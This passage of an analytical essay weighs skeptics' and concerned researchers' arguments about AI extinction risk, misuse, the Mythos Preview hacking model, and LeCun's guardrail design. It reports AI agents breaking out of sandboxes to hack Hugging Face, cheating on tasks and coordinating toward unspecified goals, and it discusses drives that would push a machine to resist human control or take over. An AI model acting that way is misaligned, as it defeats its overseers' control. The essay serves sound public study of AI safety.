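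The third meaning is that no probability estimate is meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument doesn't show whether the risk is large or small, so it counts against "negligible" as much as against "10%". A skeptic who dismisses the other side's figures as meaningless can't consistently present one in 100 million as a fact.

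Pinker's position is the hardest to classify. He told Aaronson that superintelligence is no more real than Superman's powers, which leaves unclear what probability he should give to a catastrophe caused by it. In practice, his position seems closest to Mitchell's.

### What a small probability is worth

A small probability can still matter a great deal if enough people would die. The usual way to show this is to multiply the two, which gives the expected number of deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, then

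8,000,000,000 × 0.0012 = 9.6 million, and

8,000,000,000 × 0.20 = 1.6 billion.

The 0.12% and 20% probabilities are roughly those of the typical skeptic and the typical concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, and 9.6 million is the average number of deaths over many imagined repetitions with a 0.12% chance of extinction. A government that cares only about expected deaths should work as hard to remove that chance as to prevent a disaster certain to kill 9.6 million people, about the population of Hungary.

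On this reckoning, a skeptic who says 0.12% has conceded a lot, while one who accepts Tegmark's figure for the asteroid has conceded almost nothing, because one in 100 million of 8 billion people is 80. Both would describe the risk as very small. So for anyone who reasons this way, the size of a skeptic's number matters much more than the fact that it is above zero.

The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out a permanent loss of human control that killed few people. It also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, who are the main reason some people care about AI risk.

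### Can anyone trust the numbers?

The expected-deaths calculation is very sensitive to the probability of extinction, which people are bad at judging. A probability of one in 1,000 gives 8 million expected deaths and one in 100,000 gives 80,000, but few of us have any feel for the difference between those odds. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from a long record of fires, and an engineer can use well-tested physics to work out when a bridge will fail, but neither method is available for extinction by AI. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. He also thought that stating a percentage implies expertise, so journalists who hear "10%" from a senior researcher will take it for a measurement. Even Geoffrey Hinton,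 who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio and has put the risk at 10 to 20%, calls such numbers guesses.

Those who defend estimates reply that governments have to decide what to do even if nobody gives a number. A government that does nothing about a risk has treated it as small, whether or not an official ever wrote down a percentage. Even rough figures are informative because the two sides are so far apart. Ten percent is ten million times one in 100 million, a gap too large for false precision to explain. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reasonable answer to the first point: look for policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That works when such a policy exists, but it helps less with a proposal such as a long pause in AI development, which looks obviously right at 20% and obviously wrong at one in 100 million.

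Skeptics' second objection is that expected-value reasoning would justify acting on any sufficiently frightening story. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the transcript of a debate rebuttal, compares the case for alarm to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the alternative might be eternal damnation. In a cruder version from philosophy, a stranger demands ten dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill 8 trillion people in another universe. If you give his story a chance of one in a trillion, keeping the money means eight expected deaths, so by this reasoning you should pay. If you still hesitate, he can threaten more people.

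The Pascalian objection, that a tiny chance of a huge loss shouldn't dictate what people do, is a serious problem for anyone who wants to act on tiny probabilities. It has much less force at 10%. People insure their houses against fires far less likely than that, and nobody considers this a Pascalian mistake. To use the objection, a skeptic first has to show that the probability of catastrophe is tiny, which is the point in dispute.

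A stronger form of the objection applies to averaging experts' estimates, because the average depends mostly on which alarming experts are included and so can't settle how seriously to take them. Suppose a voter gives LeCun's asteroid figure a 95% chance of being right and gives the remaining 5% to a researcher who says 10%. Her average is 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.5%, and LeCun's figure has almost no effect on it. This seems like a strong argument for caution, since she sided overwhelmingly with the skeptic. But if she also gives a 1% weight to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance at 99.99%, her estimate roughly triples.

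A skeptic can also accept this way of calculating expected lives and use it to argue for AI. If powerful AI had a 0.2% chance of preventing another disaster that would otherwise kill everyone, it would save 16 million expected lives, more than the 9.6 million in the example. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* argued more generally that AI will probably help with other existential risks. Von Wendt answered that this was irrelevant to whether AI is itself a risk. He was right about the Toronto motion, but the commenter's point is relevant to whether governments should slow AI down.

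### The row of September 2026

Until 2026, mostly researchers and their critics argued about these numbers. That changed on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a post on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt" (PBS News Hour). The post had over 150 million views within two days.

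Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Several public estimates were already at least as high. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But Hubinger's estimate was easier to understand because he named the outcome and the deadline. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

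Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that some researchers backed the warning and the Pentagon rejected it. Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The suspicion of marketing fits Coxon badly, because he had just left the company. Gold objected to Hubinger's figure and endorsed the software engineer Bryan Cantrill's complaint that technologists were irresponsible to spread such fear. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, was less surprised by Coxon than by the head of alignment science agreeing with him, since former employees had made such claims before. Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Forlini (2026) complained instead that Coxon never said what anyone was supposed to do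 about the danger.

Marcus gave the most careful skeptical answer. He defended Coxon against people who were lying about his career, and he was glad that the post had shown what people inside the two companies were thinking. But he distinguished what Coxon could know from what Coxon was speculating about. Coxon could testify that his colleagues feared extinction, though three years at AI companies didn't make him an authority on whether they were right to fear it.

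Pinker also became involved in the row. The blogger Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that in-person debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He instead published an open letter explaining why he thought AI might not be so dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about debates but called his public writing on AI dishonourable.

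None of these skeptics appears to have revised an estimate because of the row, and most had never given one precise enough to revise. LeCun expressed "zero concerns" about three weeks after Coxon's post. The row gave them little reason to change their minds, since Coxon and Hubinger were reporting beliefs that people at the AI companies had expressed for years. A better reason was the progress Axios described in the same article, which included large leaps over the previous year in AI's autonomy, its hacking ability and its use in speeding up AI research. That progress is mainly evidence about whether powerful AI will arrive soon. It is a problem for Mitchell, who said in 2023 that powerful AI would not arrive soon. LeCun had already granted that machines would outsmart people, and his low estimate rests on the safeguards.

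## Did skeptics accept the danger of people misusing AI?

Skeptics accepted the danger of misuse more readily than any other. When Griffiths asked Mitchell which of her opponents' arguments she found most credible, she said that "the bad actor scenario is the only plausible one". LeCun, asked whether AI might empower people who want to do horrible things, agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but said it had been one since "the invention of technology", when an early human first picked up a bone (The Hub published both answers). He had always held this view, and neither he nor Mitchell thought misuse made AI an existential threat.

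### The limits they set

Mitchell then asked whether AI would give people "some new, incredibly powerful way to destroy humanity", and said she didn't believe it would. Her main reason was that complex societies can be fragile but also have layers of institutions and technologies that protect them against sudden shocks, and an attacker would have to get through those layers. She thought AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but she didn't consider any of this an existential threat.

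According to a paraphrase in Video Highlight's machine-made summary, she added in her opening statement on stage that a terrorist group could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, because information on making weapons is already online. She also argued, according to the same summary, that harmful uses of a technology don't make AI research itself an existential threat. This second argument, which puts the fault on people, has some bearing on the wording of the Munk motion, but it doesn't undermine the chain of claims, because the third claim already allows for people who give AI harmful goals.

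### Somebody will try

Bengio told Griffiths that once AI smarter than people is easy to get, it is "almost certain" that someone will, through malice or misunderstanding, give it instructions that could lead to a major catastrophe. Tegmark pointed to American mass shooters as proof that some people want to kill as many others as they can. He also said that AI could do a year's worth of research in nine hours, so a person who asked it for a new weapon could get one quickly.

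Some invented numbers show how Bengio and Mitchell could both be right. Suppose 100 million people have access to such a system and one in 10 million of them would use it to attempt mass murder. That makes ten attempts on average, and the chance that nobody tries is about one in 22,000. Suppose also that an attack has to get past five of Mitchell's layers, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. Then one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, so the chance that any of the ten succeeds is about one in 10,000.

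If AI helps attackers so much that each layer stops only half of the attempts, one in 32 gets through, and the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds rises to about 27%. All five layers are still there, but together they give far less protection. So the disagreement is mostly about how much AI weakens each layer. (Even a successful attack would probably fall far short of extinction, which is a further point in Mitchell's favour.)

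Mitchell described resilience as something society already has, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat it more as something governments must build. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they recommend it as the way to deal with potentially catastrophic risks, since institutions will have to react quickly to unforeseen effects. Their version is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that the existing layers will hold. They also argue that risks arise when someone deploys AI, which gives society many opportunities to intervene. But in a case of misuse, the person deploying the AI may be the attacker, so someone else has to intervene.

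### Is the knowledge already public?

LeCun made a point similar to Mitchell's about public information in January 2024, when TIME asked him what would happen if attack proved stronger than defence. He cited a new study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which he said had found that the AI systems of the time made it no easier to plan a biological attack. He argued that these systems had learned from public data and couldn't invent anything, so a user could get the same material from Google.

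Six months earlier, Amodei had told a US Senate hearing nearly the opposite. According to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), he testified that certain steps in making such weapons involve knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that AI could help unskilled people with them. Both statements can be true if AI had the potential to supply that knowledge but didn't yet. LeCun went on to say that "future systems are a different story". This was a more valuable admission than calling misuse a legitimate concern, because it means his argument from public knowledge could stop being valid.

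The argument that AI only gives people information they could already look up no longer holds for software. By 2026, AI was finding flaws that had gone undetected for years in heavily tested programs, and nobody could have looked those up. This doesn't show that the argument also fails for biological weapons, which take more than information to make.

LeCun also argued that terrorists lack the means. In December 2023 he told Wired that they would need money, talent and 2,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that run AI) in a place where nobody could detect them, Business Insider reported. These requirements are a serious obstacle to training a large model from scratch, but much less of one to running a model somebody else has trained, which takes far fewer chips.

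### "My good AI against your bad AI"

LeCun's main reply, which he gave to Griffiths, was that well-meaning people would end up with stronger AI than criminals or terrorists because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". This argument doesn't depend on attackers being ignorant or poor. His example was social media, where companies already rely on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. In Toronto, a speaker who was almost certainly LeCun allowed that the attacker sometimes has the advantage but saw no reason to think this would always be true of AI. If Video Highlight's paraphrase is accurate, this is a concession, because his opponents need only one field in which attackers have a large advantage.

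Content moderation is a favorable example for his reply because a platform can scan every post automatically and delete a bad one for all its users at once. It can also tolerate mistakes, since one piece of propaganda that slips through usually does limited damage. In 2026 he made a similar comparison with email, saying that people fixed the spam and scams it brought, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Some spam and scams still get through, but filters work well enough when a missed message does so little harm.

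Defending software is harder than attacking it. An attacker may need only one flaw, while the defender has to find and fix as many as possible and then get each fix onto every machine that runs the program. Defenders have some advantages, though, because they know their own systems and can search them for flaws before anyone attacks.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for LeCun's argument that defenders' stronger AI would protect people from misuse. AI might help scientists design a vaccine within days, but someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the disease spread, and stronger AI might not speed up those steps much.

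LeCun told TIME that good AI would take down bad AI the way police and armies deal with criminals. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have with open-source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. His example undermines his argument, because the police are better armed than almost any mass shooter and nearly always win, but often only after people have died. A society can survive a late win against a gunman but might not survive one against an engineered pandemic.

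### The test in 2026

The argument got something close to a real test in April 2026. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Two days after the announcement, LeCun wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", NewsX reported. He was replying to a post from Aisle, a security startup, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If Aisle is right, Mythos Preview was less special than Anthropic suggested. But that would also weaken LeCun's dismissal, because attackers can download small open models too, so defenders would have less of a lead than it seems.

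Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Claude Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (with a plausible range of three to 13 months). Its advantage in finding them was less certain. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they may have been searching harder, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. In curl, a very heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up over earlier models, though Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

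So the clearest gain was in the skill attackers need most. That skill also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms.

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the defenders' results depended heavily on who had to make the repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Mozilla was the kind of defender LeCun had predicted, well funded and equipped with better AI. But much of the internet runs on open-source software that volunteers maintain. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to such maintainers by late May, and they had patched 75.

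Part of that gap arose because most of the reports were recent and some repairs go unannounced. But Anthropic also said it was adding to the load on an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Stronger AI had made flaws easier to find, but the volunteers had no more time to fix them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then still had to install the update.

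The defenders had a head start only because Anthropic withheld the model. LeCun had told TIME he preferred the opposite strategy of opening the technology as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". If everyone gets a model on the same day, defenders lead only if they use it faster, and the 75 patches are a bad sign. Whether this justifies limits on open weights is a separate dispute. Withholding the model could not preserve the defenders' lead for long, because Anthropic expected several other companies to build equally capable models soon. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations.

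LeCun's assumption that the good side has more money is also doubtful, because hostile governments do not lack chips or talent. Fox writes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI-assisted hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, but that the 2026 edition described real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors.

Cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, could be harder to defend than ordinary software, because replacing it takes a long time and a later repair can't protect a message that an attacker has already copied. Both problems would remain even if a well-funded company's AI found a weakness before any attacker did, though LeCun could then fairly say that the good side had got there first.

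### A narrower dispute about a different danger

Accepting the danger of misuse narrowed the dispute somewhat. If both sides agree that people will try to do great harm with AI, they can turn to whether the defences will hold, which is the fourth claim in the chain. Some of the evidence on that can be measured, such as how long it takes to patch software. AI can also be misused before it reaches human level. As Marcus wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, "AI doesn’t need to be AGI to cause harm!" Mitchell's doubts about human-level AI therefore don't answer the concern about misuse in general, though they are still relevant to whether misuse could cause extinction.

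This concession mostly didn't address the older question of whether people could lose control of the AI itself. Someone who says that the real problem is bad people has not conceded that AI might disobey good people. LeCun told TIME that smarter, good AI would take down AI that was bad "either by bad design or deliberately". His reply assumes that good people's AI will do what they want, which requires somebody to know how to build such AI.

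LeCun criticized the companies building AI after OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes that were supposed to contain them. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. His answer to misuse relies on well-funded good people, including those labs, so it is only as strong as his case that engineers will learn to make powerful AI safe.

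## Did skeptics move from "AI cannot be dangerous" to "safe AI will be engineered"?

LeCun, whose statements are the easiest to follow from year to year, already relied on safeguards in 2019, so he never quite moved from one position to the other. But his case came to depend on safeguards much more. In 2019 he mainly argued that machines would have no wish to dominate anyone, and he treated safeguards as something any competent designer would add. By 2023 much of his confidence rested on a specific design for safe AI that he was promoting but nobody had built. Among the other skeptics, Zador moved a little in the same direction and Mitchell didn't.

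### From drives to turbojets

LeCun said little about safe designs in 2019. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, he called the question of how to design an autonomous machine's objectives "a little too abstract" because nobody had any idea how to build such a machine. This implied that the question would be worth asking once there was a design. In 2022 he published a design himself in a position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence".

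By June 2023, Yann LeCun's main argument was that engineers could make AI safe. He told Griffiths, in an interview published by The Hub, that AI safety was "just another engineering problem". He said people couldn't yet imagine how to make human-level AI safe because nobody had invented it, and he compared demanding an answer now to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He expected engineers to build much less intelligent versions first, run them in a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and improve them step by step. On Twitter he added that nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets, because making things reliable takes continuous refinement.

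This is a good description of how most technology became safe. It works for jet engines because an engine that fails on a test stand usually fails for the same reasons it would on a wing, and because investigators can study even a terrible crash afterwards. People concerned about AI risk doubt that either will be true of superhuman AI. A machine might behave well in a sandbox and badly outside it, and nobody could investigate after a successful takeover. LeCun answers that intelligence will grow gradually, so engineers will meet each problem while it is still small.

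LeCun still made the older argument about drives in the same interview, giving the example of orangutans, which have no desire to dominate anybody. His slides for an MIT talk a month later, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), include both arguments. On one slide he calls the fear of robot takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", and on another he promises that guardrails can make AI safe.

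But his own design had weakened the argument about drives. The 2022 paper lists rough equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity among the drives that designers might build into a machine. None of these is a drive to dominate, so he didn't contradict himself. Still, a machine's drives then depend on what engineers build in and what follows from it, so even his oldest argument now relies on engineers getting the drives right.

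### "We're just not going to build it"

LeCun told Griffiths that if AI turned out to be impossible to make safe, "we're just not going to build it". He pointed to the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, including Project Orion, a rocket programme funded by the American government. He said people dropped them all because they were too dangerous.

These are real cases of restraint, but they don't show that restraint happens by itself. Governments did a lot to end Orion by signing the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, and nuclear cars offered little that petrol cars didn't. Nuclear weapons offered a decisive advantage over rivals, and several countries built them despite the danger. Powerful AI seems closer to the weapons, since a company or army that stops developing it has to worry about those that don't.

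Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are a more direct test, because LeCun called them "intrinsically unsafe". He bet in 2023 that they would disappear within five years, once developers had something more controllable. The bet runs until mid-2028, so he hasn't lost it, but in late 2026 the leading companies were still building bigger LLMs. LeCun could fairly reply that a chatbot can be unsafe without threatening humanity, but companies kept building LLMs even though one of the technology's pioneers thought them unsafe.

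One of his reasons for calling LLMs "doomed" was mathematical. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, LeCun's formula gives a 100-token answer a 37% chance of being correct and a 500-token answer less than 1%. The formula was still on his slides in January 2024, with the comment that only a major redesign could fix the problem (LeCun, 2024).

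The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and that a model can never recover from one, but models can go back and correct mistakes. At a 1% error rate per token, the formula implies that a 2,000-token proof would succeed about once in 500 million attempts. Yet by February 2026 LeCun was telling an audience in Delhi that AI could win mathematics olympiads, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). So the formula was a poor guide to how accurate LLMs would become. LeCun's complaint that nobody can fully control them doesn't depend on the formula, and has held up better.

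### How the objective-driven design works

LeCun's alternative is a machine that works out what its actions would lead to before it takes them. His MIT slides describe a cycle.

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. A planner proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. A task objective measures how far the result is from the goal, and fixed guardrail objectives add a cost for anything dangerous in the predicted states along the way.
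5. The planner changes the sequence until the total cost is as low as possible. The machine then carries out the first action or so and starts again.

Engineers already control machines with a method of this kind, called model predictive control. LeCun wants to add a world model that the machine learns, and planning at several levels. In his example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport and then fly. The level below plans how to reach the airport, by going down to the street and taking a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails.

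LeCun's machine is appealing because it would check every plan against the guardrails before acting. Chatbot developers instead train the model to prefer polite and harmless answers, and hope the training holds when a user asks something new.

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a room where a toddler is playing, and it picks the route with the lowest penalty. Each second adds 1, and the guardrail adds 1,000 times the predicted probability of hitting someone. The straight route takes 10 seconds with a 20% chance of a collision, for a total of 210. The route around the sofa takes 25 seconds with no chance of a collision, for a total of 25, so the robot goes around. Now suppose the robot's world model has never had data on toddlers and predicts that small things on the floor stay still. It puts the risk on the straight route at 0.1%. Because the guardrail relies on that prediction, it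 adds only 1, the total falls to 11, and the robot goes straight.

LeCun knew about this difficulty. His list of "problems to solve" includes planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain.

The fixed guardrails also seem to conflict with his 2019 statement that people must be able to update a machine's objectives. The 2022 paper requires the built-in costs to be immutable, closed to learning and to "external modifications", so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour. Perhaps he meant that the manufacturer could still change them between versions. But the machine would then have to allow the change, a problem his 2019 replies to Russell also left unsolved.

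### Byrnes's objection

In May 2023, Byrnes, who works full time on how to give brain-like AI good motivations, published a detailed criticism of the design, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He concentrated on the module that holds the machine's built-in costs. LeCun's paper gives this module only a few sentences, though the module determines what the machine will ultimately pursue.

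Some of the suggested drives would push the machine towards taking control. A machine with a drive to keep its battery full has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to charge it. A curious machine has a reason to stop people from limiting it to dull work. Designers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thought a machine might need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell would create the same incentives.

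LeCun's paper also suggests social drives, such as enjoying people's praise and finding their pain unpleasant. Byrnes had to guess how anyone would build these. In his version, people score each frame of video from the robot's cameras on questions like "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" Engineers then train a neural network to predict the scores and install it in the robot with its weights frozen. He pointed out that a robot could get top scores by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

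People would not have scored a scene like that as good, but the training videos would not have included it. The network has to extend its scores to situations unlike any that people labelled. The critic, a separate module that estimates the future cost of a plan, has to make estimates for plans unlike any the machine has tried. Ordinary software faces strange situations only occasionally, but a planner searches for whatever scores best, so it will tend to find situations where the scores are wrong. Byrnes therefore doubted that engineers could patch the faults one at a time.

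Byrnes's argument is strong against the paper as written but weaker against the whole approach. One commenter said that the cost module would receive the world model's summary of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might ease the scoring problem, but thought it would also make the labels harder to get right. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply by a third party, proposes changes to the design. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains run on built-in drives and some people are kind.

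LeCun appears never to have replied. A forum post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, complains that he has answered no criticism of the plan, which is hard to verify. But the MIT slides, from two months after Byrnes's post, also list "learning cost modules" among the unsolved problems. So LeCun agreed that the module needed work but disagreed with Byrnes about how much this matters. Byrnes thinks researchers should stop work on the rest of such a machine until they know how to make it care about people, because otherwise they might learn how to build a powerful machine first.

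### Does the solution count as given?

LeCun ended his interview with Griffiths by saying that he did think about AI safety, "but I have a solution. So I'm not worried". Less than a minute earlier, he had said that "we haven't built" this solution, "so we don't know if it works".

After the Toronto debate, Byrnes noticed that LeCun argued there is no existential risk because people will solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark argued that people should admit the risk so that they can solve it. He compared this to fires in cities. An outside observer can say that fires aren't much of a problem because they seldom spread through a modern city. The fire chief thinks about spreading fires all the time, because fire crews and fire codes are what stop them.

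Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if nobody works on safety and 0.1% if people do all the work that LeCun expects. Someone who includes that work in the estimate will report 0.1%, and someone who leaves it out will report 10%, even if they agree about every fact. The lower figure is reasonable as a forecast, but it stops being true if people treat it as a reason to do less of the work.

The comparison makes LeCun's position look stronger than it is in one respect. Fire departments have existed for a long time, and a city can look up how many fires spread last year, but the safeguards LeCun was counting on existed only as a plan. The plan might still work, but because it is untested, Byrnes's objection is a reason to doubt the 0.1%, and the two sides no longer agree about every fact.

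### Skeptics who relied less on engineers

Byrnes said his fire comparison didn't apply to Mitchell. She denied that there was any existential risk in the foreseeable future, so she didn't need to promise a solution. Byrnes also took her to think that LeCun's research programme would fail. She made much the same argument from common sense from 2019 to 2023, and on that view safety mostly comes with intelligence itself.

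Zador did change his position within a single Facebook thread, when he agreed that value alignment was unsolved. He gave engineers a problem to work on but, unlike LeCun, didn't offer a design.

It is less clear that Pinker shifted as LeCun did. In 2018 he argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, and by 2020 he was also telling Russell that ordinary testing would catch absurd behaviour. These arguments are compatible, so he may have held both all along. Narayanan and Kapoor have agreed in writing that alignment is unsolved, and they rely more on institutions that can absorb failures than on engineers who prevent them. The shift in the title describes LeCun's emphasis fairly well, but not skeptics in general.

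### Should AI have goals?

LeCun and Bengio continued their argument about AI design in February 2026, around the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces a post in which LeCun reported that Bengio had said at the summit that AI should make predictions without any goal, because goals would give it dangerous drives. Bengio's model for such an AI was an idealised human scientist. LeCun disagreed with "the whole premise", arguing that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He wanted machines that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails that their design forces them to obey.

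LeCun is right that every trained system has an objective in some sense, and Bengio doesn't deny it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his method changes the training objective so that the system learns to be honest. He wants to avoid a system with preferences about what happens in the world. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared the idea to a weather model, which predicts rain without wanting it to rain. Bengio conceded that he had focused heavily on predictors that aren't agents and could have explained his approach better. The predictor is only the foundation on which safe agents could be built. In a 2026 talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio also proposed using such predictors as monitors that block dangerous actions by other AI agents.

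The two proposals are therefore closer than LeCun's post suggests. A predictor that warns of an action's consequences would do some of what LeCun wants from his world model and guardrails. In the post, LeCun also agrees with Bengio that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe. He attributes this to their merely emulating the people who wrote their training text, and Bengio also wants to move away from training AI to imitate or please people.

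They still disagree about whether to trust a machine that pursues goals. LeCun proposes the kind of machine Russell described in 2019, which chooses whichever plan best serves a fixed objective, but with safeguards added. Safety "by construction" guarantees that the machine will obey its guardrails, but engineers could still write the wrong ones, which was Russell's point about the coffee robot. Bengio's plan also has a weakness, because people want AI that does things, and a company could easily attach goals to an honest predictor.

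According to Digital Watch, LeCun told an audience in Delhi that future AI will be like a staff that will "do our bidding" even when it is smarter than its boss. Professors and politicians manage people smarter than themselves, but those people work for wages, fear the law and mostly share their employers' idea of decent behaviour. A machine without human drives would have none of those reasons to cooperate, so its obedience would have to come entirely from its design.

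### Does good behaviour carry over?

On one MIT slide, the answer to how to solve the alignment problem is "Through trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". This can work only if a machine that behaves well in tests also behaves well in situations the tests did not cover. By 2026 researchers had some evidence on whether this happens, but it came from LLMs, not from LeCun's design.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The training carried over even though giving advice is quite different from acting well under temptation. It also helped to train models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's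 statement of how Claude should act and why. This is the kind of progress by experiment that LeCun predicted, and it counts against his claim that LLMs are simply uncontrollable.

The same experiments show that test scores can be misleading. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, likewise wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

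LeCun can reply that he would expect this of LLMs. But a guardrail that engineers train on examples would also have to carry over to new situations, which is what worried Byrnes. A mistake in an immutable guardrail would be more serious, because it would remain until somebody replaced the guardrail.

Sandboxes had also failed outside the laboratory, in the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. LeCun thought the agents had simply done what people asked. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio treated that summer's incidents as misalignment. He wrote that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody specified. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a machine can do the task it was given by means nobody wanted. Russell had been warning about this since his coffee robot example.

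LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the hack. But in 2019 he expected proper safeguards because he thought only someone "unbelievably stupid" would build a super-intelligent machine without them. By October 2026 he was criticizing the labs' security and telling Forlini that the head of one leading AI company was "deluded". If he is right about them, the people currently building the most powerful AI are not the competent engineers his argument relies on.

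## What have those who warn of catastrophe conceded?

Those who warn of catastrophe have mostly conceded that they are uncertain. Bengio granted that alignment may prove solvable and that he didn't know when superhuman AI would come. Hinton calls his probability of catastrophe a guess, and Yudkowsky has acknowledged that progress didn't go quite as he expected. All three still think the danger is serious.

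### Bengio before and after GPT-4

In the 2019 Facebook thread, Barzov asked whether people knew enough to build a fault-proof, friendly superintelligence. Bengio said no, but he had reasons to think such machines were "not for tomorrow" and that researchers had intellectual tools that might lead to solutions, "or maybe not!" He also agreed that LeCun had made good points, saying that people have much more control over machines than over each other because they can design and train a machine's objective. He hoped that a machine that learned its values would handle unforeseen cases better than one following hard rules. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* has the full exchange.

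These concessions mattered because LeCun's case rested on that kind of control. But Bengio also thought future systems might be clever enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives. He wrote that as tools and organisations become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react. This is a fair answer to LeCun's point that Facebook noticed a bad objective and replaced it.

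In June 2023 Bengio told Griffiths that he didn't think GPT-4 was "dangerous by itself". He said the systems of the day answered from something like intuition and lacked the deliberate reasoning that lets people check a thought before acting on it. He didn't know whether researchers would find what was missing in a few years or in decades (The Hub). So he accepted much of what Mitchell said about current AI. This did little to weaken his case, because he would have been worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, given that governments had already spent decades doing "not much" about climate change.

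His bigger change of mind went in the other direction. He told Griffiths that recent advances had changed his view of the danger, even though they came only from more computing power and data. He also admitted to Griffiths that he should have been paying more attention to what it means to build tools more powerful than their makers. These admissions helped his own side of the debate.

### The question that Bengio and Tegmark didn't answer

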